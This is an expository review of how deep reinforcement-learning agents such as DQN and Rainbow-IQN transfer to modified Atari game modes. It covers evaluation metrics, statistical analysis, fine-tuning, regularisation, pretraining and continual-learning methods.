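### Human-normalised score and performance change

Two other measures don't need variant-trained agents. The human-normalised score, which is standard in Atari research, places an agent between a random player and a person. Blüml and colleagues define it as

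$$\text{HNS} = \frac{A-R}{|H-R|}$$

where $A$ is the agent's score, $R$ a random player's and $H$ a human expert's. A score of 0 means the agent plays like a random player, and 1 means it plays like the expert.

The human-normalized score puts games with very different scoring on one scale, but it measures transfer poorly. Blüml and colleagues take $H$ from professional game testers who played the default games, so the score in a variant compares an agent playing the variant with a person playing the default game. It can also hide a large loss if the agent started far above human level. Their IMPALA agents stayed above the expert level on average in the altered games, yet lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games compared individually.

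To measure the loss itself, they use performance change:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{(T-R_{\text{var}})-(D-R_{\text{def}})}{|D-R_{\text{def}}|}$$

Here $R_{\text{var}}$ and $R_{\text{def}}$ are a random player's scores in the variant and in the default game. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent has fallen to the level of a random player. If a random player scores nothing in either version, performance change is the agent's variant score divided by its default score, minus one. A random player hardly ever crosses the road in Freeway, so the performance change in m4d0 is about −50%.

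The choice of floor matters a great deal here too. A player who only pushes up, ignoring the traffic, scores about 23 in the default game and 7.5 in m4d0. If these scores replace the random scores as the floor, the agent's lead over the floor is 8.4 crossings in the default game and 8.3 in m4d0, so performance change is only about −1%. However, agents trained in m4d0 beat the same player by 22 crossings, so the transferred agent showed much less skill than agents can learn in this variant.

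Performance change measures how much the agent's lead shrank, while the share above the floor measures how much of the variant's achievable skill the agent has. Publishing all the raw scores is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they want. Delfosse and colleagues ask users of JAXtari to report the score in the base game, the score in the modified game and the performance change. The floor and, where feasible, the variant-trained score would be worth adding.

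Delfosse and colleagues also plot the absolute value of the performance change, which shows how sensitive an agent is to changes of any kind. It can't show that the agent got worse, because an improvement counts the same as a loss and noise alone gives a value above zero. It should therefore be reported alongside the signed change.

### A stronger agent in every variant of three games

Rusu and colleagues used the share of the variant-trained score, with no floor, to test an agent called Rainbow-IQN. Like Rainbow, it replays experience selectively, corrects for overestimated values, and includes three steps of actual reward in its value targets. But it predicts the distribution of future rewards with a newer method, implicit quantile networks (IQN).

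They trained this agent separately in all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, for 200 million steps each, four times as long as Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN. They also tuned the training settings for each version. The values they list make 32 combinations, each trained with two random seeds, so a full search takes 64 runs per version. They kept the three best agents from each version, then tested those from each game's default version on every variant of that game without further training.

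Their published scores give the following shares of the variant-trained score:

| Game | Variants | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 31 | 1% | 9% | 55% |
| Breakout | 23 | 9% | 58% | 192% |
| Freeway | 15 | 0% | 3% | 100% |

Rusu and colleagues describe this as a "surprising amount" of positive transfer, but add that the transferred policies are generally far from optimal. Most of the good results are in Breakout. In the typical Space Invaders or Freeway variant, agents trained on the default game scored less than a tenth as much as agents trained on the variant.

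### Averaging without being misled by a few variants

The mean for the 15 Freeway variants is 15%, five times the median, because three variants with high shares pull it up. Averaging performance change causes the same problem. The change usually can't fall much below −100% but has no upper limit, so one large gain can cancel out several large drops.

Blüml and colleagues therefore use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. For $n$ results in ascending order, with $n$ divisible by four, it is

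$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)}$$

For the Freeway variants, dropping the three lowest and three highest shares gives 3%.

When some games have more variants than others, Blüml and colleagues first average the variants within each game, so that no game has more weight than another. They then take the interquartile mean over all games and training seeds. For human players, they first take the interquartile mean of each person's games and then the ordinary mean across people, so that everyone counts equally.

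The 95% interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. The computer draws a new set of results from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of these means form the interval. "Stratified" means that it resamples within each game, so every game stays in every set. Bootstrapping doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, which Atari scores often don't. But it can't make up for having few training runs, because with three seeds per game, the computer can only resample those three results.

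The interquartile mean also discards information that may matter. The three Freeway variants it drops from the top, m0d1 (100%), m4d0 (55%) and m4d1 (39%), are the only ones that keep the default level of traffic. In the other 12, which all have heavier traffic, the agents never reached 7%. The summary figure of 3% is fair for a typical variant, but it doesn't show the most useful finding, that the policy works to some extent as long as the traffic doesn't get heavier.

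### Finding out which changes matter

The analysis of variance (ANOVA) that Rusu and colleagues used looks for such patterns systematically. They had three scores for each version of a game, one per agent. For each factor, ANOVA calculates

$$F = \frac{\text{variation due to the factor}\,/\,\text{its degrees of freedom}}{\text{variation within versions}\,/\,\text{its degrees of freedom}}$$

The variation is a sum of squared differences from an average, and its degrees of freedom are the number of independent comparisons in that sum. A factor with two settings has one degree of freedom. Space Invaders has 96 scores across 32 versions, which leaves 96 − 32 = 64 degrees of freedom within versions.

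If a factor has no effect, $F$ should be around 1. For the wider cannon in Space Invaders it was 319. The p-value is the probability of getting an $F$ at least that large if the factor did nothing. Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, but with many comparisons some will fall below 0.05 by chance. Rusu and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by the number of versions, giving a threshold of about 0.0015 for Space Invaders.

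By this standard, every factor except zigzagging bombs affected the default-trained agents' scores. The wider cannon in Space Invaders, the traffic level in Freeway and the rules in Breakout had the strongest effects.

The average scores show how large the first two are. The default-trained agents averaged 389 points across the 16 Space Invaders versions with the normal cannon and 67 across those with the wider one. In Freeway, they averaged 24.4 crossings in the four versions with default traffic and 0.6 in the other 12.

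In Breakout, by contrast, the effect of the rules comes mostly from higher scores. The default-trained agents averaged 292 points under Breakthru rules, compared with 114 under the standard rules and 100 in Timed Breakout. ANOVA on raw scores shows that a factor matters but not that it harms transfer, so the averages are needed to determine the direction of the effect.

### What the interactions show

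Rusu and colleagues attribute much of the agents' trouble with combined changes to interactions between the factors. Changes sometimes do extra damage when they occur together, but a different kind of interaction seems to be at work in much of Space Invaders.

Moving shields alone cut the default-trained agents' score from 2,168 to 427, and the wider cannon alone cut it to 106. These losses add up to 3,802 points, far more than the original score. With both changes, the agents scored 132. Since the score can't go below zero, two changes that each remove most of it are bound to interact. The same pattern holds across the grid. Moving shields lowered the average from 589 to 190 in versions with the normal cannon, but with the wider cannon the average went from 62 to 71.

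Freeway has a clearer case of extra damage from combining changes. The harsher collision penalty lowered the agents' scores by only 0.1 crossings in default traffic, and varying speeds lowered them by 14.8, but the two together lowered them by 20.0. A harsher penalty makes little difference to an agent that rarely gets hit, but varying speeds probably lead to more collisions, so the penalty matters more. This would also explain why the penalty affected transferred agents when it had no significant effect on agents trained in the variants, which could learn to avoid being hit.

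The exact $F$ values are less reliable than these averages. Each version's three scores come from the best three agents in a large search, which are likely to be more alike than agents from three ordinary training runs. This reduces the variation within versions and inflates $F$. Rusu and colleagues also found that the errors departed somewhat from the bell curve that ANOVA assumes, and they recommend relying only on the strongest effects. The effects of the cannon and the traffic are large enough to be credible despite these problems.

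### How an agent can score above 100%

In four versions of Timed Breakout, agents trained on the default game scored 113% to 192% as much as agents trained for just as long on the version being tested. The four versions were the plain timed game and the one with a steerable ball, each with both paddle widths.

The agents' share was 163%, but they did not transfer perfectly. They scored 117 in the plain version, less than half of the 265 they got in the default game. The share was this high because the agents trained on the variant scored only 72. Rusu and colleagues call these low scores their most surprising result, since the timed game is so similar to the standard one.

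Something probably went wrong in training. As a comparison for their fine-tuning experiment, Rusu and colleagues also trained agents from scratch for just 10 million steps, and these scored 82 in the plain timed game. The agents that scored 72 had 20 times as much training. The two sets of runs used different ranges of settings, so the longer training may not have caused the lower score, but this method can clearly score higher than 72.

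The default-trained agents seem to have coped much better with Breakthru than with Timed Breakout by one measure, and much worse by the other. In plain Breakthru they scored 317, which is 120% of their default score but 82% of the variant-trained agents' score. In plain Timed Breakout they scored 44% of their default score but 163% of the variant-trained agents' score. I would not rank these two variants without first training better agents for the timed game.

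### Starting from a different variant

Most people start with the default game, but it isn't necessarily the best version for training an agent to play other variants. Rusu and colleagues tested this by taking agents trained on nearly every version of a game and running them on its other versions. They recorded the results in a transfer matrix, a table with one column for each training version and one row for each test version.

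Transfer is often better in one direction than the other. In Space Invaders, agents trained with moving shields got 57% of the default-trained agents' score when the shields stood still. With moving shields, default-trained agents got only 26% of the variant-trained agents' score. For a variant with both moving shields and fast, zigzagging bombs, the figures were 38% for variant-trained agents in the default game and 13% in the other direction. Perhaps a policy that copes with moving shields can treat a fixed shield as one that is not currently moving.

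The percentages for Freeway look similar. Agents trained in the heavier traffic of m1d0 got 49% in the default game, while default-trained agents got 1% in m1d0. But 49% is only 16 crossings, fewer than the 23 or so that an agent would make by just pushing up.

In the Freeway results, the scores listed for default-trained agents match, almost to the last digit, those the transfer matrix lists for agents trained in m0d1, which has the default traffic but a harsher penalty. The matrix has no results for default-trained agents in other Freeway variants. One of the two labels is probably wrong. Both versions have the same traffic, so a mislabeling shouldn't affect the conclusion that agents trained in that traffic fail in heavier traffic.

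Rusu and colleagues then compared four ways to choose an agent for a variant, without using any agent trained in that variant:

- Use the default-trained agent.
- Pick one of the other agents at random for each episode.
- Find the three agents that do best in the variant and pick one of them at random for each episode. They call this "top3".
- Use the single best agent.

The top3 method had a median above 40% of the variant-trained score in all three games and beat the default-trained agent in each. Picking at random from all the agents did worse than using the default-trained agent in Breakout. Choosing the training version carefully evidently helps, but simply switching away from the default game may not.

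The 40% figure can be misleading for Freeway. In m1d0, the best agent from another version was trained in m1d1, which has the same traffic and differs only in the penalty. That agent got 103%, and the next two got 19% and 17%. The top three averaged 46%, mostly because of the m1d1 agent.

Choosing the top three or the best, like picking a checkpoint by its score in the variant, isn't strictly zero-shot. The result is an estimate of what a good choice could achieve.

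### Do the DQN and Rainbow-IQN results conflict?

Farebrother and colleagues concluded that DQN's policies do not generalise well, but a similar experiment with Rainbow-IQN found a surprising amount of transfer. Results on the seven variants that both studies used suggest that this is not simply because Rainbow-IQN is a better agent. The last two columns use the score of the best single action from the DQN study as the floor for both agents.

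| Variant | DQN, share of variant-trained score | Rainbow-IQN, same measure | DQN, share above floor | Rainbow-IQN, share above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 4% | 1% | – | −22% |
| Freeway m1d1 | – | 1% | – | −18% |
| Freeway m4d0 | 53% | 55% | 37% | 42% |
| Breakout m12d0 | 64% | 9% | 63% | 8% |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 34% | 26% | 12% | 16% |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 20% | 11% | −8% | −5% |
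| Space Invaders m9d0 | 35% | 17% | 1% | −4% |

Rainbow-IQN kept a smaller share of the variant-trained score than DQN did in five of the six variants where they can be compared. Counting only the score above the floor, the two agents do about equally poorly in Space Invaders, and Rainbow-IQN does much worse than DQN in Breakout.

Tuning each variant separately and keeping the best three runs, neither of which Farebrother and colleagues did, partly explains the higher variant-trained scores. These choices can't explain the more optimistic conclusion, because the variant-trained score is the denominator and raising it makes transfer look worse. They do make the Freeway comparison much more informative. DQN averaged only 4.8 crossings when trained in m1d0, so its transferred agents were being compared with an agent that had failed to learn the variant. Rainbow-IQN made 25.8 crossings when trained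 there, while its default-trained agents made 0.4. The variant can therefore be learned, and the default-trained agents' collapse in heavier traffic is a real failure to transfer.

The raw scores also give little evidence that stronger agents transfer better. In default Space Invaders, Rainbow-IQN scored 2,168 points, about three times DQN's 699. In the three shared variants, the transferred Rainbow-IQN agents scored 427 to DQN's 259, 132 to 140, and 148 to 179. Rainbow-IQN was clearly better only in the first variant, so nearly all of its extra skill was specific to the default game.

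The most striking case is Breakout with invisible bricks, where the transferred DQN agents scored 43 and the transferred Rainbow-IQN agents scored 22, even though the Rainbow-IQN agents scored 265 in the default game. Rainbow-IQN agents trained with invisible bricks reached 247, so an agent doesn't need to see the bricks to score well. I suspect the default-trained agents had learned to aim at particular parts of the wall, which a weaker player doesn't do, and could no longer aim well when they couldn't see it. Alternatively, a screen with no visible wall may have been so unlike anything in training that the network's value estimates became meaningless.

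The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. The second gives a more favourable impression largely because it uses a wider choice of variants, including 22 more versions of Breakout, and starts from a lower expectation. Rusu and colleagues note that nothing guarantees sensible value estimates on unfamiliar screens, so they treat any useful play as a pleasant surprise. Farebrother and colleagues expected a robust policy to still play well after small changes, and both agents did badly by that standard.

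It is unclear whether the poor transfer of Rainbow-IQN comes from the algorithm, the longer training or the tuning for the default game, since all three changed at once. Testing copies of Rainbow-IQN saved after 50 million steps would help to separate the first two. If those copies did better with invisible bricks than the finished agents, longer training would be the likely cause.

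## Letting the agent go on learning in the variant

After the zero-shot test, Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned their DQN agents in the variants and compared them with networks trained there from random weights. They also changed how DQN trained in the default game to see whether this would give fine-tuning a better starting point.

### Dropout and the weight penalty

Farebrother and colleagues used two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout and the L2 penalty. Such remedies are known as regularisation.

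Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units each time it processes a training example. This makes memorising harder because no particular small group of units is always available.

The L2 penalty discourages large weights by adding the sum of their squares to the error that DQN tries to reduce:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]+\lambda\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

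Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\theta^-$ is the older copy that computes the target. The first term is DQN's usual error. The second pulls every weight towards zero with a strength set by $\lambda$, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

DQN's network has three convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and two fully connected layers, which turn those patterns into action values. Farebrother and colleagues dropped 5% of the units in the convolutional layers and 10% in the first fully connected layer, and set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. They chose these values after testing five dropout settings, five values of $\lambda$ and all 25 combinations on Freeway, with five runs of each.

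In that search, moderate dropout helped in both m1d0 and m4d0, while the penalty alone helped only in m1d0. Heavy dropout could stop the agent from learning at all. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the network then favours one action, or a sequence of actions, whatever is on the screen.

The settings were chosen to balance the default score against the zero-shot scores in those two variants, so the regularised results for Freeway are not strictly zero-shot. The other three games are a cleaner test.

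### A small effect without further learning

The table shows how the regularised agents performed in the variants with their weights frozen. The last column gives the change divided by its standard error, and values between about −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

| Variant | Regularised agents (standard deviation) | Change from plain DQN | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 5.8 (3.5) | +5.6 | 3.6 |
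| Freeway m1d1 | 4.4 (2.3) | +4.3 | 4.2 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 20.6 (0.7) | +4.8 | 8.8 |
| Hero m1d0 | 116.8 (76.0) | +34.7 | 0.7 |
| Hero m2d0 | 30.0 (36.7) | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 31.0 (8.6) | −12.4 | −2.0 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 456.0 (221.4) | +197.1 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 146.0 (84.5) | +5.6 | 0.1 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 290.0 (257.8) | +111.0 | 0.9 |

Only Freeway shows a clear gain. In m1d0 the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8. But an agent that only pushes up does about as well in both m1d0 and m1d1, so regularisation may have done little more than make the agents push up more often. The gain in m4d0 is more convincing, because the score of 20.6 is far above the 7.5 an agent gets by only pushing up.

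In Freeway, plain DQN's scores in the busier variants rose and then fell as training on the default game continued, whereas the regularised agents' scores kept rising for most of training. This supports the idea that plain DQN was overfitting.

In Breakout, the zero-shot score fell from 43.4 to 31.0 with regularisation. The regularised agents were worse at Breakout even in the default game, scoring 34.1 after 50 million frames, compared with 72.5 for plain DQN. The default score also fell in the other games, from 31.4 to 25.9 in Freeway, from 9,034 to 6,506 in Hero and from 699 to 623 in Space Invaders. Longer training closed most of the gap in Breakout but not in Space Invaders, where the regularised agents scored 617 after 100 million frames and plain DQN scored 927.

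Farebrother and colleagues accept this drop in performance, since someone might give up some performance on one task to adapt better to later ones. They conclude that regularisation alone isn't enough to make a policy carry over to variants, and that it helps most when the agent goes on learning in the variant.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

For the fine-tuning experiment, they took agents trained for 50 million frames in the default game and trained them for another 50 million in each variant. They did this with both plain and regularised agents, again averaging over five runs. The next table also gives the scores of plain DQN trained from scratch in the variant.

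| Variant | Plain, 10M | Plain, 50M | Regularised, 10M | Regularised, 50M | Scratch, 10M | Scratch, 50M | Scratch, 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 2.9 | 22.5 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 | 4.4 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Hero m1d0 | 220.7 | 496.7 | 322.5 | 4,104.6 | 326.9 | 1,425.2 | 5,026.8 |
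| Hero m2d0 | 74.4 | 92.5 | 84.8 | 211.0 | 116.3 | 326.1 | 323.5 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 11.5 | 69.1 | 48.2 | 96.1 | 17.7 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 617.8 | 926.1 | 701.8 | 1,033.5 | 203.6 | 753.6 | 979.7 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 482.6 | 799.4 | 656.7 | 920.0 | 193.6 | 698.5 | 906.9 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 354.8 | 574.1 | 519.0 | 583.0 | 173.0 | 518.0 | 567.7 |

Fine-tuning succeeded most clearly in Space Invaders. Even without regularisation, agents fine-tuned for 10 million frames scored 618 points in the variant with moving shields, three times the score of agents that started from random weights.

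In Hero's m2d0, by contrast, fine-tuned plain DQN agents scored only 92.5 points, compared with 326.1 for those trained from scratch, a gap of nearly four standard errors. Weights trained on the first mazes were a worse starting point for the later ones than random weights.

Fine-tuning can also lower an agent's score before raising it. Plain DQN's score in Breakout with invisible bricks fell from 43.4 before fine-tuning to 11.5 after 10 million frames. The early updates may have overwritten useful behaviour before the agent had enough experience of the new game to replace it. The regularised agents improved from 31.0 to 48.2 over the same period.

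Regularised agents scored higher than plain ones in all nine variants after both 10 million and 50 million frames of fine-tuning. Some of the differences are small, but their advantage is much more consistent than in the zero-shot test.

After 50 million frames of training in each variant, the regularised agents also beat agents trained from scratch in eight of the nine. The exception is Hero m2d0, where the regularised agents scored 211.0 and the agents trained from scratch scored 326.1. This gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it may not be a real loss, but there is no sign that the regularised start helped.

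### A head start in Freeway

The largest gains came in Freeway's heavier traffic, where the regularised agents made 25.4 crossings in both m1d0 and m1d1, while most runs from scratch failed.

Farebrother and colleagues point out that a network trained in the default mode tends to push up, so in mode 1 it completes some crossings by luck and starts learning sooner than an untrained one. This head start isn't necessarily a transfer of road-crossing skill. They compare it to optimistic initialisation, an old technique that starts a learner with high value estimates so that it tries actions it might otherwise neglect.

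The benefit is real, but a much simpler method might provide it. An experimenter could train a new network for the same number of frames, making its random exploratory actions mostly "up". If it also reached about 25 crossings, most of the apparent transfer would come from finding the first rewards.

In m4d0, where agents can easily learn from scratch, fine-tuning a regularised network improved the final score by only 2.3 crossings, but it saved time. After 10 million frames, the fine-tuned agents scored 22.6 and the agents trained from scratch scored 4.4.

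### Keeping only the early layers

In image recognition, people often keep a trained network's early layers, which detect general visual features, and retrain the rest. This could also work for game variants, because the variant looks like the default game. The value of an action depends on the variant's rules, so perhaps only the last layers need replacing.

Farebrother and colleagues tested this with the regularised networks. They copied over some of the layers, gave the others random weights, and then trained everything in the variant. These are the scores after 50 million frames:

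| Variant | Convolutional layers kept | First fully connected layer also kept | Whole network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 25.4 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 25.4 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| Hero m1d0 | 1,949.1 | 3,085.3 | 4,104.6 |
| Hero m2d0 | 455.2 | 307.6 | 211.0 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 63.7 | 89.1 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 998.1 | 989.6 | 1,033.5 |
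| Space Invaders m1d1 | 836.3 | 883.4 | 920.0 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 581.0 | 586.7 | 583.0 |

Keeping the whole network usually worked best. One likely reason is that a game-playing agent gathers its own training data. With a random last layer, it plays badly and rarely reaches the interesting parts of the game, so it has less to learn from, whereas an image classifier sees the same labelled pictures however bad its last layer is.

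Freeway m1d0 fits this explanation well. The agents that kept only their visual layers again made almost no crossings, which suggests that the valuable part of the default training was the tendency to move up, stored mainly in the later layers. The choice of layers to keep mattered much less in Space Invaders, where even a poor player earns rewards quickly.

Hero m2d0 is a clear exception to Farebrother and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning the whole network was consistently better. Agents that kept only the convolutional layers scored 455.2, more than twice the score of those that kept everything. They were also ahead after 10 million frames, by 232.1 points to 84.8. If the default-trained agents had memorised what to do in particular rooms, as their zero-shot scores suggested, the later layers would hold much of that behaviour. Discarding those layers would leave the agent able to recognise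 walls and enemies without tying it to the old route.

### Counting the frames

A fine-tuned agent has had more training in total, including its training in the default game, than an agent trained from scratch for the same time in the variant. Whether this matters depends on who has to do the default training and how many variants it is reused for.

Suppose the default training takes $P$ frames, fine-tuning takes $F$ frames per variant, and training from scratch takes $S$ frames per variant to reach the same score. For $n$ variants, fine-tuning is cheaper when

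$$P+nF<nS,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n>\frac{P}{S-F}$$

Farebrother and colleagues compare fine-tuning for 50 million frames with training from scratch for 100 million. For a single variant the totals are equal, because the fine-tuned agent has already trained for 50 million frames. Two variants of the same game can share that initial training, so fine-tuning takes 150 million frames in all, compared with 200 million from scratch. The difference grows by 50 million frames with each further variant.

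This only counts as a saving if the scores match. The regularised fine-tuned agents clearly beat the 100-million-frame agents in Freeway's mode 1 and probably beat them in Breakout. They were slightly ahead in all three Space Invaders variants, but those margins could be due to chance. They were behind in Freeway m4d0 and both Hero variants.

Training on the default game adds essentially no computation if someone wants a default agent anyway or can download one. This is less true of the regularised agents, because they play the default game worse. The count also leaves out the search for regularisation settings, which took 175 runs of 50 million frames each, or 8.75 billion in total. Anyone who can reuse the published settings can skip this search, though nobody knows how well those settings suit other games.

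### Fine-tuning with a twentieth of the data

Rusu and colleagues trained their default-trained Rainbow-IQN agents for another 10 million steps in each variant, compared with 200 million for their variant-trained agents. They used neither dropout nor a weight penalty. As a control, they trained agents from random weights for 10 million steps in each variant. The medians below, calculated from their published scores, are shares of the variant-trained agents' score.

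| Game | From scratch, 10M | Default agent, zero-shot | Default agent, fine-tuned 10M | Variants where fine-tuning beat scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 16% | 9% | 64% | 31 of 31 |
| Breakout | 38% | 58% | 100% | 22 of 23 |
| Freeway | 27% | 3% | 57% | 14 of 15 |

Fine-tuning beat equally long training from random weights in 67 of 69 variants, so even a policy that transfers badly is usually a good starting point. This control is essential in Freeway, where Rainbow-IQN learns quickly even from random weights. Without it, the whole rise from 3% to 57% would seem to come from the default training.

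In Freeway m2d1, which combines heavy traffic with the harsher penalty, the fine-tuned agents scored zero. Agents trained from scratch averaged 0.74 crossings in the same time, and the 200-million-step agents reached 27. The fine-tuned agents were biased towards the default policy, which never crossed this road, so they probably found no reward to learn from.

Agents also struggled to adapt to Breakout's invisible wall. Fine-tuning raised the score from 22 to 70, but agents trained for 200 million steps in that variant scored 247. The 100% median for Breakout overstates how well fine-tuning worked, because it includes the timed variants, where the agents trained from scratch scored suspiciously low.

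The oddest result is in Space Invaders, where Rusu and colleagues also gave the default-trained agents another 10 million steps in the default game. The agents' score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. In the variant with moving shields, fine-tuned agents scored 8,950, more than five times as much as the variant-trained agents. Transfer can't explain an improvement in the game the agents had already trained on. The fine-tuning runs allowed larger updates than the original training did, which may have helped the agents get unstuck.

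This makes the baseline less reliable in Space Invaders, since the agents trained for 200 million steps were evidently far from their limit. A better control would be to train the variant-trained agents for another 10 million steps with the same fine-tuning settings. If they improved just as much, the jump would have little to do with training on the default game.

In Freeway, the Rainbow-IQN results suggest that regularisation isn't essential for adapting quickly. After 10 million steps in m1d0, the fine-tuned Rainbow-IQN agents made 23.6 crossings, compared with 2.9 for plain DQN and 20.2 for regularised DQN. The comparison is loose because Rusu and colleagues started from longer-trained agents and kept the best three runs from a search over 18 combinations of settings, with two seeds each.

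### Pretraining on several variants or games

An agent that has seen only one version of a game cannot tell which features are permanent. If the shields move in some training games and stand still in others, the agent gets some evidence that their position can change.

Taiga and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained IMPALA on several modes and difficulties of one game, then fine-tuned it on variants it hadn't seen. For a fixed amount of pretraining data, agents that had trained on more variants generalised better. But they needed larger networks to perform well as the number of variants grew, so training a standard small Atari network on more variants may help less.

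Pretraining on many variants changes what the test measures. An agent trained only on the default game faces a kind of change it has never seen, whereas a pretrained agent may have seen the same change in another combination. In a factorial game like Space Invaders, the experimenter can hold back either a combination of familiar changes or every mode with one kind of change, such as invisible aliens. Holding back a whole kind of change is much closer to the original zero-shot test.

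Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, pretrained one large network on the default versions of 40 games. It learned offline, meaning only from recordings of earlier DQN agents' play. The network used the same visual layers for all 40 games and a separate final layer for each game's action values.

They then fine-tuned this network on Freeway m1d0, Hero m1d0 and Breakout m12d0, keeping the visual layers and resetting the later ones to random weights. After 3 million frames of play in each variant, it did much better than the same network trained from scratch, and it outscored the DQN agents that Farebrother and colleagues had trained for 50 million frames.

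The comparison with DQN is less impressive than it sounds because DQN is a weak baseline in Freeway m1d0. It also doesn't count pretraining, which used 400 million to 2 billion recorded moves, depending on the dataset. The comparison with the same network trained from scratch is fairer, but it uses only two runs per method.

The recordings included the default versions of Freeway, Hero and Breakout, so the experiment can't show how much the other 37 games contributed. Pretraining the same network on only one game's default version would separate the effect of that version from the effect of the other games. Some evidence suggests that a wide range of games isn't enough by itself. Kumar and colleagues tried online fine-tuning on Space Invaders, which was not among the 40 games, and it didn't work well with any of the pretrained networks they tried.

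The pretraining task matters too. Kumar and colleagues also pretrained a network to fill in hidden patches of Atari screens, and its frozen features did poorly in the variants. They suspect that such features miss small visual details that matter for play. In Breakout, for example, the ball takes up only a few pixels, so a network can reconstruct most of the screen accurately and still miss the ball's position. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares several pretraining tasks on 10 million recorded moves from 50 Atari games, and finds that learning to identify objects and follow how they move helps across different environments.

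### Variants as a sequence of tasks

All these experiments measure how well the agent does in the new variant, but none of the fine-tuning results above shows how well it still plays the old one. Continual learning studies train one agent on a series of tasks and measure both what it reuses from earlier tasks and what it loses. Losing an earlier skill while learning a new one is called catastrophic forgetting.

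Atari modes suit this research because they are a ready-made series of related tasks. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Space Invaders and Freeway alongside a set of robot-arm tasks. Space Invaders tests fast reactions to changing enemy behaviour, and Freeway tests learning from rare rewards as the traffic changes.

The simplest measure of forgetting is the drop in an agent's score on a task between the end of training on it and the end of the series. When the tasks are variants of one game, the reference point for complete forgetting should be the score of an agent that never trained on the task, rather than zero. Rusu and colleagues' agents trained only in Freeway m1d0 got about half the usual score in the default game. An agent that learned the default game, moved on to m1d0 and kept half its default score might therefore have forgotten everything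 specific to the default game.

One way to prevent forgetting is to freeze the agent's existing networks and add a new one for each new task. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) do this with CompoNet in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, and test it with PPO on Atari variants as well as robot tasks. The new network takes the screen as input, weights each earlier policy's suggestion, and then adjusts the mixture.

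Suppose one old policy gives "up" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2. If the new network weights them at 0.75 and 0.25, the mixture gives "up" a probability of 0.725, which the network can then raise or lower. If an old policy already works in the new variant, the network only has to learn to follow it. If none does, the network can learn its own policy and override the mixture.

Malagón and colleagues report that CompoNet achieves better transfer and performance than alternative methods. Its number of weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas in some earlier designs it grew with the square of that number because each new network was connected to all the previous ones. However, CompoNet avoids forgetting by storing every policy, and the agent is told which task it is in. This is easier than adapting to an unannounced change, as a person must when the shields start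 moving.

In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use ten Space Invaders modes as tasks and try to limit forgetting without keeping a separate network for each. One network learns the current task, and a second learns to imitate the policies from all the tasks so far, using a stored sample of about 1% or 2% of each task's training data.

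They define forgetting by how much the policy changes in the situations that mattered for the old task:

$$\text{CF}=\sum_s \mu_{\text{old}}(s)\;d\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}(s)$ is how often the old policy visited situation $s$ in the old task, and $d$ measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. The weights come from the old policy because the new one may no longer reach situations that used to be important, so weighting by its visits could leave changes there uncounted.

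This measure doesn't always track the score. In Freeway, pushing up has the same effect whether or not the player presses the button. Suppose an agent used to choose plain "up" 90% of the time and "up" with the button 10% of the time, and now does the reverse. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice for $d$, its forgetting is about 1.76 even though it plays exactly as well as before. The change in score is therefore worth reporting too.

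Sun and colleagues also address negative transfer, the problem seen in Hero, where the old training made the agent learn worse than it would have from scratch. Before each new task, their method briefly tries three starting points: the network from the last task, the one that imitates all earlier policies, and a randomly initialized one. It then uses whichever scores best.

The DQN results suggest that an agent's early score can be a poor guide to whether to keep training it or start from scratch. In Hero m2d0, the plain default-trained agents began with 33.9 points, more than any single repeated action earns, but ended up far behind agents trained from scratch. In Space Invaders m1d1, they began with fewer points than the best repeated action earns but finished ahead of agents trained from scratch, with 799 points to 699. Training briefly from each starting point and comparing the results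 might predict the outcome better, although the early slump in Breakout shows that this could mislead too.

The order of the tasks could also affect the results. Malagón and colleagues note that neural networks are highly sensitive to task order, and Rusu and colleagues' agents transferred better from moving shields to fixed ones than the other way round. Ten modes can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so a result from one order is weak evidence about the others.

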